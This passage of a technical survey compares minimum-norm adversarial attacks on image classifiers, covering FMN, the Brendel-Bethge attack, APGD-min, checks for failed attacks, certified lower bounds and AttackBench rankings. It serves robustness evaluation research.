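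FMN also did well at a fixed radius, where one would expect PGD to have the advantage. On two ordinary ImageNet networks, with 1,000 queries and an L2 budget of 0.15, FMN changed the class of about 66% of images, compared with about 61 to 62% for PGD.

### Tuning FMN

FMN uses a fixed loss, optimiser and step-size schedule. *HO-FMN* makes all three adjustable and searches for the best combination for each network. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023), an earlier version of this work, left the radius rule unchanged because the rule adjusts only a single number. Mura and colleagues then removed the initial distance estimate, which would need an extra gradient for any loss other than the difference of logits. They found that the estimate saves queries early on but hardly changes the final result.

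The search covers 12 combinations of loss, optimiser and schedule. For each combination, it runs FMN with 32 sets of parameters and fits a statistical model to the results to predict which parameters to try next. The aim is to find the parameters that give the smallest median edit.

Mura and colleagues tested only the L∞ norm, so their results don't show how much tuning would shorten L2 edits. On 12 networks trained to resist attacks, the top-ranked combination reduced accuracy at the standard budget by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points more than the original FMN. The best loss was usually a logit difference divided by another gap between logits. As in ALMA, the division cancels the scale of the logits, so the same step size works for more networks.

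The comparison with APGD is closer than the paper's summary suggests. The FMN combination that tuning had ranked first beat APGD on four of nine CIFAR-10 networks, lost on four and tied on one. Mura and colleagues report seven wins for tuned FMN, but they count whichever of three combinations did best on the test images.

Tuning also takes time. One combination took about 263 seconds on a batch of 128 images, so trying all 12 would take over 50 minutes for each network. Tuning makes sense for someone measuring thousands of images on one network, but hardly for someone who needs a single edit.

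### The Brendel-Bethge attack: following the boundary inward

DDN and FMN normally start at the original input and cross the boundary repeatedly. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from an input that the network already assigns to another class, and follow the boundary toward the original. They adapted the idea from the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which uses only the network's final decisions. The newer attack, named after Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, uses gradients as well:

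1. Find a misclassified starting point, such as a real image from another class.
2. Search along the line between it and the original input, in up to 10 halving steps, for a point close to the boundary.
3. Compute the gradient b of the margin at the current point x̃.
4. Choose the step s that brings x̃ + s as close as possible to the original input x, subject to three conditions: the step must end on the straight-line approximation of the boundary, stay within the allowed range and be no longer than a set limit.
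5. Repeat from the third operation.

The first condition in the fourth operation is b·s = −g(x̃). The paper omits the minus sign, but without it the step would double the margin instead of removing it. Without the range and length limits, the L2 step would go straight to the projection of the original input onto the approximate boundary, the point that FAB also uses. The length limit, called the trust region, keeps the step within the area where the approximation is reliable.

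Suppose the search in the straight-line example starts at (4, 0), where the margin is −2. Halving finds the boundary at about (3.33, 0). The search then moves along the boundary to the nearest point, (1.2, 1.6), in a single step if the trust region allows a length of 2.67.

Finding a starting point takes some extra work. For an untargeted edit, Brendel and colleagues started from the nearest sample image that the network classified differently, so they needed the network's predictions for a whole set of images. A targeted search needs to start from an image that the network already assigns to the target class.

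The starting point can also affect the result. In the earlier ellipse example, a search that begins on the far side of the ellipse can stop at an edit of length 1.45, although the shortest edit has length 0.464. Running the attack from several starting points reduces this risk. With one parameter setting, the performance loss relative to the best result over all settings and runs was 4% with five runs and between 15% and 19% with a single run.

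The fourth operation is itself an optimisation problem. General-purpose solvers were too slow and unstable for it, so Brendel and colleagues wrote their own, which they report adds little to the running time. Pintor and colleagues' measurements support this for most untargeted L2 searches. On the ordinary MNIST network, the Brendel-Bethge attack took 4.4 milliseconds per forward pass and FMN took 4.5. For targeted searches on the same network, Brendel-Bethge took 26.2 milliseconds and FMN took 4.5.

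Brendel and colleagues report the following median L2 lengths for untargeted edits to 1,000 images per network. They tried many settings for each attack and ran each setting five times. Logit pairing is a variant of adversarial training.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | Brendel-Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
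| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Reduced ImageNet, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The largest gains were on the first two MNIST networks. Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are more reliable near the boundary, whereas an attack that starts at the original image may get stuck where the defence has made gradients uninformative. Their attack usually came close to its final L2 result within 10 to 20 queries, while the Carlini-Wagner attack often needed several hundred iterations.

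Pintor and colleagues, including Brendel, later tested the attack on the same L∞-trained MNIST network with 1,000 steps and three random starting images. They got a median of 1.34 when they took the best run for each image and 1.82 when they used one setting for all images. Both are larger than the 1.15 that Brendel and colleagues had reported, and the choice of starting points may explain part of the difference.

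### APGD-min: converting a fixed-budget attack

Scionis and colleagues combine Auto-PGD with FMN's way of adjusting the radius. Their attack, APGD-min, keeps APGD's gradient updates and changes the radius separately for each image:

1. Set the first radius from the straight-line estimate of the boundary distance, as FMN does.
2. Take an APGD step and project the edit back within the radius.
3. After a success, shrink the radius toward the length of the shortest successful edit. After a failure, expand it. The rate of change falls along a cosine curve.
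4. Multiply the step size by the ratio of the new radius to the old one.
5. At set checkpoints, halve the step size and restart from the best edit found so far.

The fourth operation keeps the step in proportion to the radius. If the radius falls from 2 to 1.9, a step of 0.2 becomes 0.19. Without this scaling, a step that suited the first radius could be too coarse for a much smaller one.

Scionis and colleagues use APGD-min with either cross-entropy or the logit-difference ratio that did well in *HO-FMN*. APGD-min's L2 results come from attack ensembles, so they don't measure its performance alone. The largest L2 ensemble, which relies mainly on PDGD and ALMA, gives APGD-min 2,900 of its 12,000 queries. DDN and FMN were also candidates, but the selection procedure gave them no queries. They may still work well alone, because the procedure can leave out an attack that finds much the same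 edits as the others.

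## Checking an edit: failed searches, invalid results and lower bounds

A search returns an edited input and the length of the edit. The edited input may still have its original class, and even if the class has changed, a much shorter edit may exist. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least computation.

### Does the class still flip?

The simplest check is to run the original and edited inputs through the model again and compare the predictions. The check should use the saved file rather than the values in memory, because clipping and rounding can change the input after the search ends.

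Clipping at the end brings every value back into the allowed range, but it can undo the edit. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) measured a similar effect in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* by limiting how far an attack could change any single value. Attacks that applied the limit at every step kept up to 88 percentage points more of their success than attacks whose finished edits were clipped. These were L1 attacks, which make large changes to a few values, so an L2 edit would probably lose less from clipping.

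Rounding to 256 brightness levels matters most for very short edits, because it erases any change smaller than half a level, or 1/510. An edit spread evenly over n numbers disappears when its length is below √n/510, which is 0.055 for an MNIST image and 0.11 for a CIFAR-10 image. The best methods find edits of about 0.1 on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Real edits are uneven, so their larger components remain after rounding, but the edit and its length change. One should therefore round before checking the class and measuring the length. Someone who only wants to locate the boundary can skip the rounding, as long as they report skipping it.

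The same file can also get different classes on different runs, because computers round after every addition and the order of a sum affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when worked from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum among many parallel units and may add the partial results in the order they arrive, which can change from run to run.

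In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) measured this on a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, at points where the exact score was zero. Across 1,000 identical runs in 64-bit arithmetic, the computed score varied by up to about 0.9 billionths in either direction. Deliberately changing the order of addition widened this to 3 billionths. After the researchers moved the points 2.4 billionths from the boundary, no order they tried changed the class. Lower precision widens the affected zone.

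Shanmugavelu and colleagues also tested graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as a set of linked papers. Repeating the runs barely changed the average accuracy. The effect was larger when they ran other calculations on the same GPU, chosen to produce an unfavourable order of addition. After one attack, these calculations reduced the number of correct classifications from 316 to 303 out of 500. They describe the largest drop as 4.6% and attribute it to this attack, but the drop from 316 to 303 is 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of the correct classifications.

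A minimum-norm edit is especially sensitive to these effects because it ends at a tie, where the margin is 0, but making the edit slightly longer can guard against them. In the straight-line example, where the margin falls by 5 per unit of length, lowering it from 0 to −0.001 adds only 0.0002 to the edit. Repeating the forward pass with different batch sizes and on different machines shows how much the margin varies, and so how much extra length is enough.

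### Has the search failed?

An edit can pass all these checks and still be far too long. A common reason is masked gradients, which don't lead a search to the misclassified inputs nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several causes and a way around each.

A step in the model may have no usable gradient. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.65 and 0.66 both become 1111110000, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues run the real step on the forward pass and substitute a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the step leaves the image almost unchanged, as a noise filter does, the approximation can pass the gradient straight through. Thermometer encoding's inventors had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ changes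 of up to 0.031, but this attack reduced it to 0%.

Numerical saturation has a similar effect, as with defensive distillation, where the remedy is to use the logits.

Randomness is another cause. If a model randomly resizes or crops each image, the gradient from one run applies only to that run's version of the image, so the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Some defences first run a long optimisation that moves the input toward typical images, and gradients computed through all its steps can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker can instead write the input as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the optimisation would leave unchanged, and search over z.

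Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences without mathematical guarantees that were accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. Adversarial training, by Mądry's group, did not rely on masked gradients and kept 47% accuracy. Most of these tests used L∞ budgets, but two of the seven defences claimed robustness in L2.

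They list four warning signs, and every gradient-masking defence they knew of showed at least one:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative attack.
- An attack that doesn't use the model's gradients does better than one that does.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds misclassified inputs within a radius where the gradient attack found none.

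The third sign is the easiest to notice with a minimum-norm search. This kind of search doesn't limit the size of the edit, and the allowed range contains images of every class, so if the search returns no edit for even one input, that is a sign of failure.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of advice into six automatic tests:

| What goes wrong | Test | Remedy |
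|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation gives an error | Use a smooth approximation on the backward pass, or the logits if the softmax is saturated |
| Noisy gradient | At 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001, the loss differs by at least 10% on average | Average the loss over random changes |
| Successful result discarded | The last point keeps its class, but an earlier one did not | Return the best point found |
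| Search stopped too early | Over the last 10 iterations, the best loss improved by at least 1% of its total range | Use more iterations or larger steps |
| Wrong model attacked | The edit fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include every part of the real model in the loss |
| Search stuck | The attack fails even with no size limit | Change the loss |

The two gradient tests come before the attack and need only a few images. The tests for discarded results, early stopping and wrong models follow the attack. If the attack still fails and none of these tests has found a problem, the last test checks whether the search is stuck.

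The versions of PGD in four widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had succeeded. A program looking for a minimum-norm edit has to keep the shortest successful edit it finds, which may not come from the last step or the step with the lowest loss.

Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to seven defences, using 100 images for each. Accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and between 0% and 9% under the corrected ones. One original evaluation had stopped PGD after 10 steps, and continuing to 100 steps reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%. As controls, they tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and no indicator was triggered for either.

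One of the seven cases shows a weakness of losses that divide one logit difference by another, as the best loss in *HO-FMN* does. For inputs far from the training data, a defence that rejects suspicious inputs gave every class nearly equal logits, so the loss divided by almost zero. An attack using a loss of this kind left the defence with 20% accuracy, while the same attack with cross-entropy left it with 2%. Trying at least two losses is therefore a useful precaution that takes little effort.

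Pintor and colleagues also tested six recent defences, checking ten images for each. Even with no limit on the size of the change, the attack failed on at least one image for every defence. They call all six published evaluations unreliable. The failures show that the attack gets stuck, but not how much lower the accuracy would be under a better attack.

These tests use L∞ attacks with a fixed budget. For a minimum-norm search, one can track the size of the smallest successful change found so far instead of the loss, and continue if it is still falling. Pintor and colleagues warn that passing all six tests doesn't rule out a stronger attack, and ruling one out requires a lower bound.

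### Lower bounds from the slope

A lower bound is a distance within which no boundary edit exists. The simplest kind limits how steeply the margin can fall. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs a and b,

|g(a) − g(b)| ≤ L‖a − b‖₂

The margin has to fall from g(x) to zero before the class can change, so the distance to the boundary is at least g(x)/L. In the straight-line example, with g = 10 and L = 5, this bound is 2, which is the exact distance. If we knew only that L was at most 50, the bound would be 0.2. With several classes, the margin over each other class has its own L, and the smallest ratio of margin to L is the bound.

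A good value for L is hard to find. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, note that computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard. An easy upper limit is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. If one layer stretches by up to 5 and the next by up to 10, the limit is 50. But the second layer may hardly stretch the change that the first layer stretches most, so the true constant may be far smaller.

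A local constant, which limits the slope only near x, can give a better bound. The curved example g = 10 − 3d₁ − 4d₂ + d₁² has no finite constant over all inputs, because its slope keeps growing with distance. Within 1.41 of x, though, the gradient is never longer than 7.07, so the margin, which starts at 10, cannot reach zero inside that radius. DeepFool's edit had length 2.32, so the boundary distance must lie between 1.41 and 2.32, and the true value is 2.21. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports that local constants increased the average guaranteed L2 radius to 6.14 times the radius from a trivial bound.

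Other methods enclose each ReLU's output between straight lines and calculate how far the logits could move. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared the resulting lower bounds with PGD's upper bounds on MNIST, using the L∞ norm. For ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the upper bounds were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds. Loose lower bounds and edits that are longer than necessary both widen this gap, and measuring how much each contributes requires the true distance, which an exact solver can find. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used one in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) and showed that even on small MNIST networks, the best L∞ lower bound could be less than half the true distance.

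### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works without a Lipschitz constant, but it changes the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and predicts the class that the original classifier chooses most often. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise, and p_B that of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the smoothed prediction cannot change within an L2 radius of

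R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the case of a straight boundary. If the boundary is 0.64 away, the noise crosses it when its component toward the boundary exceeds 0.64, or 1.28 standard deviations, which happens 10% of the time. The proof shows that a straight boundary is the worst case, so no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

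In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which runs the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculates a lower limit for p_A with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is at or below 0.5, the method gives no answer. Otherwise the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the lower limit for p_A, with a 0.1% risk that the guarantee is false. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the radius at σ = 0.5 is only about 1.9. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports speeding up certification nearly tenfold by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the model.

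The radius applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it is not a lower bound on the size of an edit that flips the original classifier. Suppose the original assigns class A everywhere except in a thin slab between 0.05 and 0.06 away from x. Noise with σ = 0.5 lands in the slab only 0.8% of the time, so smoothing guarantees a radius of about 1.2, even though an edit of length 0.05 flips the original.

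### Exact solvers

A ReLU network can be described exactly with linear constraints and yes/no variables. If a ReLU's input v lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, Tjeng and colleagues describe its output y by

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v
y ≤ ua, y ≤ v − l(1 − a)
a = 0 or 1

If a = 1, these constraints force y to equal v, and if a = 0, they force y to be zero. A mixed-integer solver then searches over the possible values of a, using bounds to discard most combinations without trying them. It can minimise an L1, L2 or L∞ distance, although L2 needs a solver that accepts quadratic objectives.

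How hard the search is depends less on the number of ReLUs than on how many could switch on or off within the region searched. Tjeng and colleagues tested a network with 48,064 ReLUs and allowed L∞ changes of up to 0.1. On average, only 312 ReLUs could switch, so the rest needed no yes/no variable. Savings like this let them verify a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but only within a small fixed radius. Finding the nearest edit is harder if no radius is known. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) minimised L1 distance, which was manageable only for the smaller MNIST networks.

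Exact answers show how often gradient searches fail. On one MNIST network with an L∞ budget of 0.4, PGD produced an error rate of 39.2%, while the true worst-case rate was 49.0%. On a network of the same design with a budget of 0.1, PGD produced a rate of 4.1%, and the true rate was 4.4%. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was most likely to miss an edit when its length was close to the budget.

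Carlini, Katz and colleagues (*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, 2017) measured the excess length directly. They used Reluplex to check whether a misclassified input exists within a given distance, and narrowed that distance by bisection to within 0.001. Their MNIST network had only 72 hidden neurons. For each of 10 images and 9 target classes, they started from an edit found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, adapted from L2 to L∞ or L1.

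Where Reluplex finished, the attack's L∞ edits were within about 12% of the minimum on average. On a second network, which had adversarial training, its L1 edits were within about 6%. In many cases, however, the shortest edit was 30 or 40% shorter than the attack's. Gradient descent had moved away from the shortest edit at the start. Adding random steps before the descent hardly helped, but the search found the shortest edit when its first small step was toward it. Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 L∞ searches on the ordinary network, so the average may not represent the harder cases.

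The same method confirmed that adversarial training had moved the boundary. For the 35 searches that finished on both networks, the average L∞ distance rose about 4.2-fold, from 0.039 to 0.165, although the boundary had moved closer in 7 of them.

For L2, Jordan and colleagues developed GeoCert, which explores a ReLU network's linear pieces outward from the input:

1. Compute the distance from x to each face of the piece that contains it.
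2. Take the nearest face not yet examined. If it lies on the decision boundary, stop, because its distance is the boundary distance.
3. Otherwise cross the face into the next piece, add the distances to that piece's faces and return to the second step.

GeoCert still gives a useful answer if it stops early, because the distance to the next face is always a valid lower bound on the size of the smallest edit. A known edit speeds up the search, since GeoCert can ignore any face farther away than the edit's length. A Lipschitz bound on the margin also helps by showing which faces are far from the boundary.

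Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks with 40 and 70 hidden neurons that distinguish 1s from 7s. The exact L2 distances to the decision boundary averaged 1.61 and 1.56. Fast-Lip, a method from Weng and colleagues that uses local slopes, gave lower bounds of 1.32 and 1.29 in about a hundredth of a second per image. GeoCert took 22 and 5 seconds, while a mixed-integer solver took 6 and 4. With three hidden layers of 20 neurons, neither exact method finished in five minutes.

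GeoCert's edits were on average 31.6% shorter than the Carlini-Wagner attack's, so the attack's edits averaged 46% longer than the minimum. This is the most direct evidence here on L2 edits, but it comes from the caption to a set of sample digits, and the caption doesn't give the number of images or the attack's settings. The result isn't a reliable correction factor for other networks.

### How far L2 guarantees reach

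*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current state of the art for certified L2 robustness. Lipschitz networks keep L small by design, so that g/L gives a useful radius. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales this approach to billions of parameters, lists the share of images that earlier networks classify correctly with a guarantee:

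| Dataset and network | No change | L2 radius 0.14 | L2 radius 0.28 | L2 radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, LOT | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |

LipNeXt improves on nearly all the results in its comparison, but not on AOL's 49.0% at the largest CIFAR-10 radius, an L2 distance of roughly 0.4. Guarantees therefore reach that distance for about half the images. For Rony and colleagues' DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network, the shortest edits found had a median length of 0.82. The networks differ, so the two figures aren't lower and upper bounds on the same boundary distance.

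These guarantees apply to networks designed to have them, and GeoCert computed its exact L2 distances on networks with a few dozen hidden neurons. Neither gives a close lower bound on the size of the edit needed to flip an ordinary ImageNet classifier's decision. For such a classifier, the practical test is to run other searches and see if any finds a shorter edit.

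## Which method finds the smallest edits, and at what cost

Published results are a poor guide to which searches to run. In three earlier comparisons on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's edits ranged from 17% longer than the Carlini-Wagner attack's to five times as long.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why such results can't be compared directly. Researchers test on different models and use different measures, such as the success rate at one radius or the median edit length. Software libraries contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. Some attacks also use far more computation than others because they restart or tune themselves as they run. Giving every attack the same number of iterations doesn't equalize the computation, since one iteration may take two queries or many.

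### One query limit for every attack

AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues published in peer-reviewed form in April 2025, tests attacks under the same conditions. It covers 20 attacks in 102 versions, taken from six libraries and from the inventors' code. The attacks run against five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, including one ordinary network for each dataset. Every attack is untargeted, uses its default settings, and can make up to 2,000 queries per image.

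A wrapper around the model counts the forward and backward passes, so the attack's code doesn't need to change. After an image has used up its queries, the wrapper always returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running but can't improve its edit. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful edit, in case the attack returns a worse one.

Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search over radii. For L2, AttackBench starts at a radius of 1 and doubles it after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has one radius that fails and one that works, it bisects between them. Ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each run gets about 100 steps.

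These rules suit some attacks better than others. The Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, was limited to 2,000 queries, one two-hundredth of what its original settings allow. The ranking shows which attacks work well with default settings and a limited number of queries. Other attacks might find smaller edits if given more time.

### Scoring an attack

AttackBench scores the whole robustness curve, written ρ_a(ε) for attack a and edits of length up to ε. The area under this curve is

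AUREC_a = ∫ ρ_a(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_min

A better attack has a smaller area. To see how small the area could be, take the shortest edit that any attack in the pool found for each image. The curve drawn from these edits is the attack frontier, and ε_min is the length at which it reaches zero. The Attack Optimality Index, or AOI, is then

AOI = (ρ(0)·ε_min − AUREC_a) / (ρ(0)·ε_min − AUREC_frontier)

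where ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images. An attack that finds nothing scores 0, and one that matches the frontier on every image scores 1. Scionis and colleagues use the name AOI for what AttackBench calls local optimality.

Suppose a model classifies three inputs correctly and two attacks find edits of these lengths:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Area up to 3.5 | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
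| Attack A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.167 | 0.952 |
| Attack B | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.167 | 0.952 |
| Shorter edit for each input | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1 |

The frontier reaches zero at 3.5. Here the area is the average edit length, with any edit longer than 3.5 counted as 3.5. For attack A, this gives (1.0 + 2.0 + 3.5)/3 = 2.167, and the AOI is (3.5 − 2.167)/(3.5 − 2.1) = 0.952. Attack B gets the same score with different edits, and the two attacks combined score 1.

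Because of the cut-off at 3.5, the score doesn't show how badly an attack does on the hardest input. Attack A's third edit could be 40 long instead of 4 without changing its score. The hardest input also sets the scale for the others. If both attacks needed an edit of length 35 for the third input, A's score would rise to 0.997, although its other two edits would be no shorter. A one-point difference in AOI therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in length.

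### The L2 ranking

The table gives AOI as a percentage for the five CIFAR-10 networks. Each attack is run from either its original code or AdvLib, a library by two of AttackBench's developers. The targeted version of APGD aims at several classes in turn, but any misclassification counts as a success.

| Attack | Ordinary | Certified defence | Trained for unseen attacks | Masked gradients | Adversarial training | Average |
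|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| APGD, targeted | 98.9 | 78.6 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 97.5 | 92.2 |
| PDGD | 97.9 | 82.3 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 96.8 | 91.7 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
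| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 58.0 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 40.7 |

The average scores of the top five attacks differ by about two points. On the ordinary network, every attack except DeepFool scored between 96 and 99, so the choice among them hardly matters there. The averages differ mainly because of the three networks in the middle columns. The clearest example is ALMA, which scored highest on the adversarially trained network but very low on the network with masked gradients. FAB and DeepFool failed almost completely on that network, probably because both use the local slope to calculate how far to step.

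DDN also scored highest on the ImageNet networks, at 98.6, followed by targeted APGD at 98.1. The basic iterative method, which repeats small fast-gradient steps, scored 97.3, FMN scored 97.1, and ordinary APGD scored 95.9. Cinà and colleagues tested only nine L2 versions on ImageNet, after dropping some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10.

Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient, as DDN does, and few use Adam or momentum. None of the attacks ranked first keeps its step size constant.

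Some of AttackBench's developers also helped invent DDN, ALMA and FMN, so they were partly ranking their own work. The common query limit and public code make the results easier to check, and ALMA's low average suggests that the benchmark doesn't simply favour their attacks.

### The same attack from different libraries

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, FMN scored 96.4 in AdvLib and 48.0 in Foolbox. The basic iterative method averaged 88.3 in Foolbox and 22.6 in ART across all five networks. On the ordinary network, the original DeepFool code scored 67.2 with 28 queries, while ART's version scored 47.9 with all 2,000 queries.

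APGD's L1 score on CIFAR-10 was 90.9 with the original code but 26 with ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points instead of one. Each radius therefore took more queries, and the search ended before it reached the smaller radii. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one is enough.

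Rounding also seems to explain the gap between AdvLib's two DDN versions, which scored 98.0 and 82.4 on the network trained for unseen attacks. The better one is labelled "NQ", presumably for "no quantisation", meaning that it doesn't round pixel values. The frontier for this network reaches zero at a length of about 0.12, short enough for rounding to erase much of an edit.

A low score may also mean that the attack never properly ran. Foolbox's version of the Brendel-Bethge attack averaged 30.9, but that score is weak evidence about the method itself. The attack's success rate on the ordinary network was 5.4%, and the network already misclassified 5.2% of the images before any attack. The attack made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it didn't reach the stage where it follows the boundary.

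Some of the published scores are doubtful. For APGD in Torchattacks, Cinà and colleagues list one forward pass, no backward passes and a success rate of 5.2% on the ordinary network, which means the attack found no new misclassifications. The score should be about 0 by their own formula, but their table gives 66.2. On ImageNet, their text gives the original APGD code an L2 score of 36.2, but their table groups it with AdvLib's 95.9 as a similar result.

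These scores apply to the versions that Cinà and colleagues tested. Later releases may behave differently, so an installed version is worth testing on a problem with a known answer. One such problem is a linear classifier whose margin is 1 − 3d₁ − 4d₂ after an edit (d₁, d₂) to the starting point (0.5, 0.5). The shortest edit that reaches the boundary is (0.12, 0.16), with length 0.2. An attack that returns a much longer edit has a bug or unsuitable settings. Passing this test doesn't show that the attack will work on a deep network, so the default loss, the number of restarts and any rounding also need checking.

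### Combining attacks

No single attack matched the frontier on every image, which is a reason to combine several. Scionis and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of queries among the attacks. They used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They built their ensembles on 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13.

The L2 pool contained ALMA, DDN, FMN, PDGD, PDPGD and APGD-min. Each attack could also run against the nine most likely wrong classes, and all except ALMA and DDN could restart from five random points. The selection worked as follows:

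1. Run every attack for up to 1,000 queries and record its shortest edits every 10 queries.
2. Start with an empty ensemble.
3. For each way of giving more queries to one attack, divide the gain in average AOI by the number of queries added.
4. Make the addition with the largest ratio, then repeat the third step until the budget runs out or nothing improves the score.

The table shows how the L2 ensembles divide their queries, including restarts and targeted runs.

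| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| PDGD | 1,400 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
| APGD-min, logit-difference ratio | 1,100 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| APGD-min, cross-entropy | 500 | 900 | 1,100 |

The two studies used different networks, so ALMA's large share and DDN's absence don't necessarily contradict AttackBench's results. All 30 defences rely on adversarial training, and ALMA also did best on AttackBench's adversarially trained network. ALMA might well have received fewer queries if the selection had included defences with masked gradients.

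Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles with AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence at one fixed radius: two versions of APGD, then FAB, then Square, which doesn't use gradients. To draw a curve for AutoAttack, the researchers ran it at ten radii and joined the results with straight lines.

The L2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's AOI on 12 of the 13 held-out networks with either 4,000 or 12,000 queries. The average AOI was 97.1 for AutoAttack, 98.8 for the smallest ensemble and 99.6 for the largest. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network trained against L0 attacks, where AutoAttack scored 99.99 and the largest ensemble scored 99.95.

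This comparison favours the ensembles somewhat, because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks and leaves out AutoAttack's results. Accuracy at RobustBench's usual radius is a more independent test. On all 13 networks, the L2 ensembles lowered this accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did. With 12,000 queries, accuracy was on average 1.5 percentage points lower under the ensembles than under AutoAttack. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Under the L∞ norm, AutoAttack did better by an average of 0.2 points.

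On the held-out networks, AutoAttack used between 372 and 7,006 queries per image to test a single L2 radius. It tends to use more on robust networks, because the early attacks fail on more images and the later attacks then have to run on them. The ensembles use a fixed number of queries per image and give the whole curve across radii in one evaluation.

Even an AOI of 100% would mean only that no other attack in the pool found a shorter edit, since the frontier isn't a lower bound on the true distance. The pool also contains only gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it can't reliably evaluate defences that mask gradients or contain steps without a usable gradient.

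### What one radius hides

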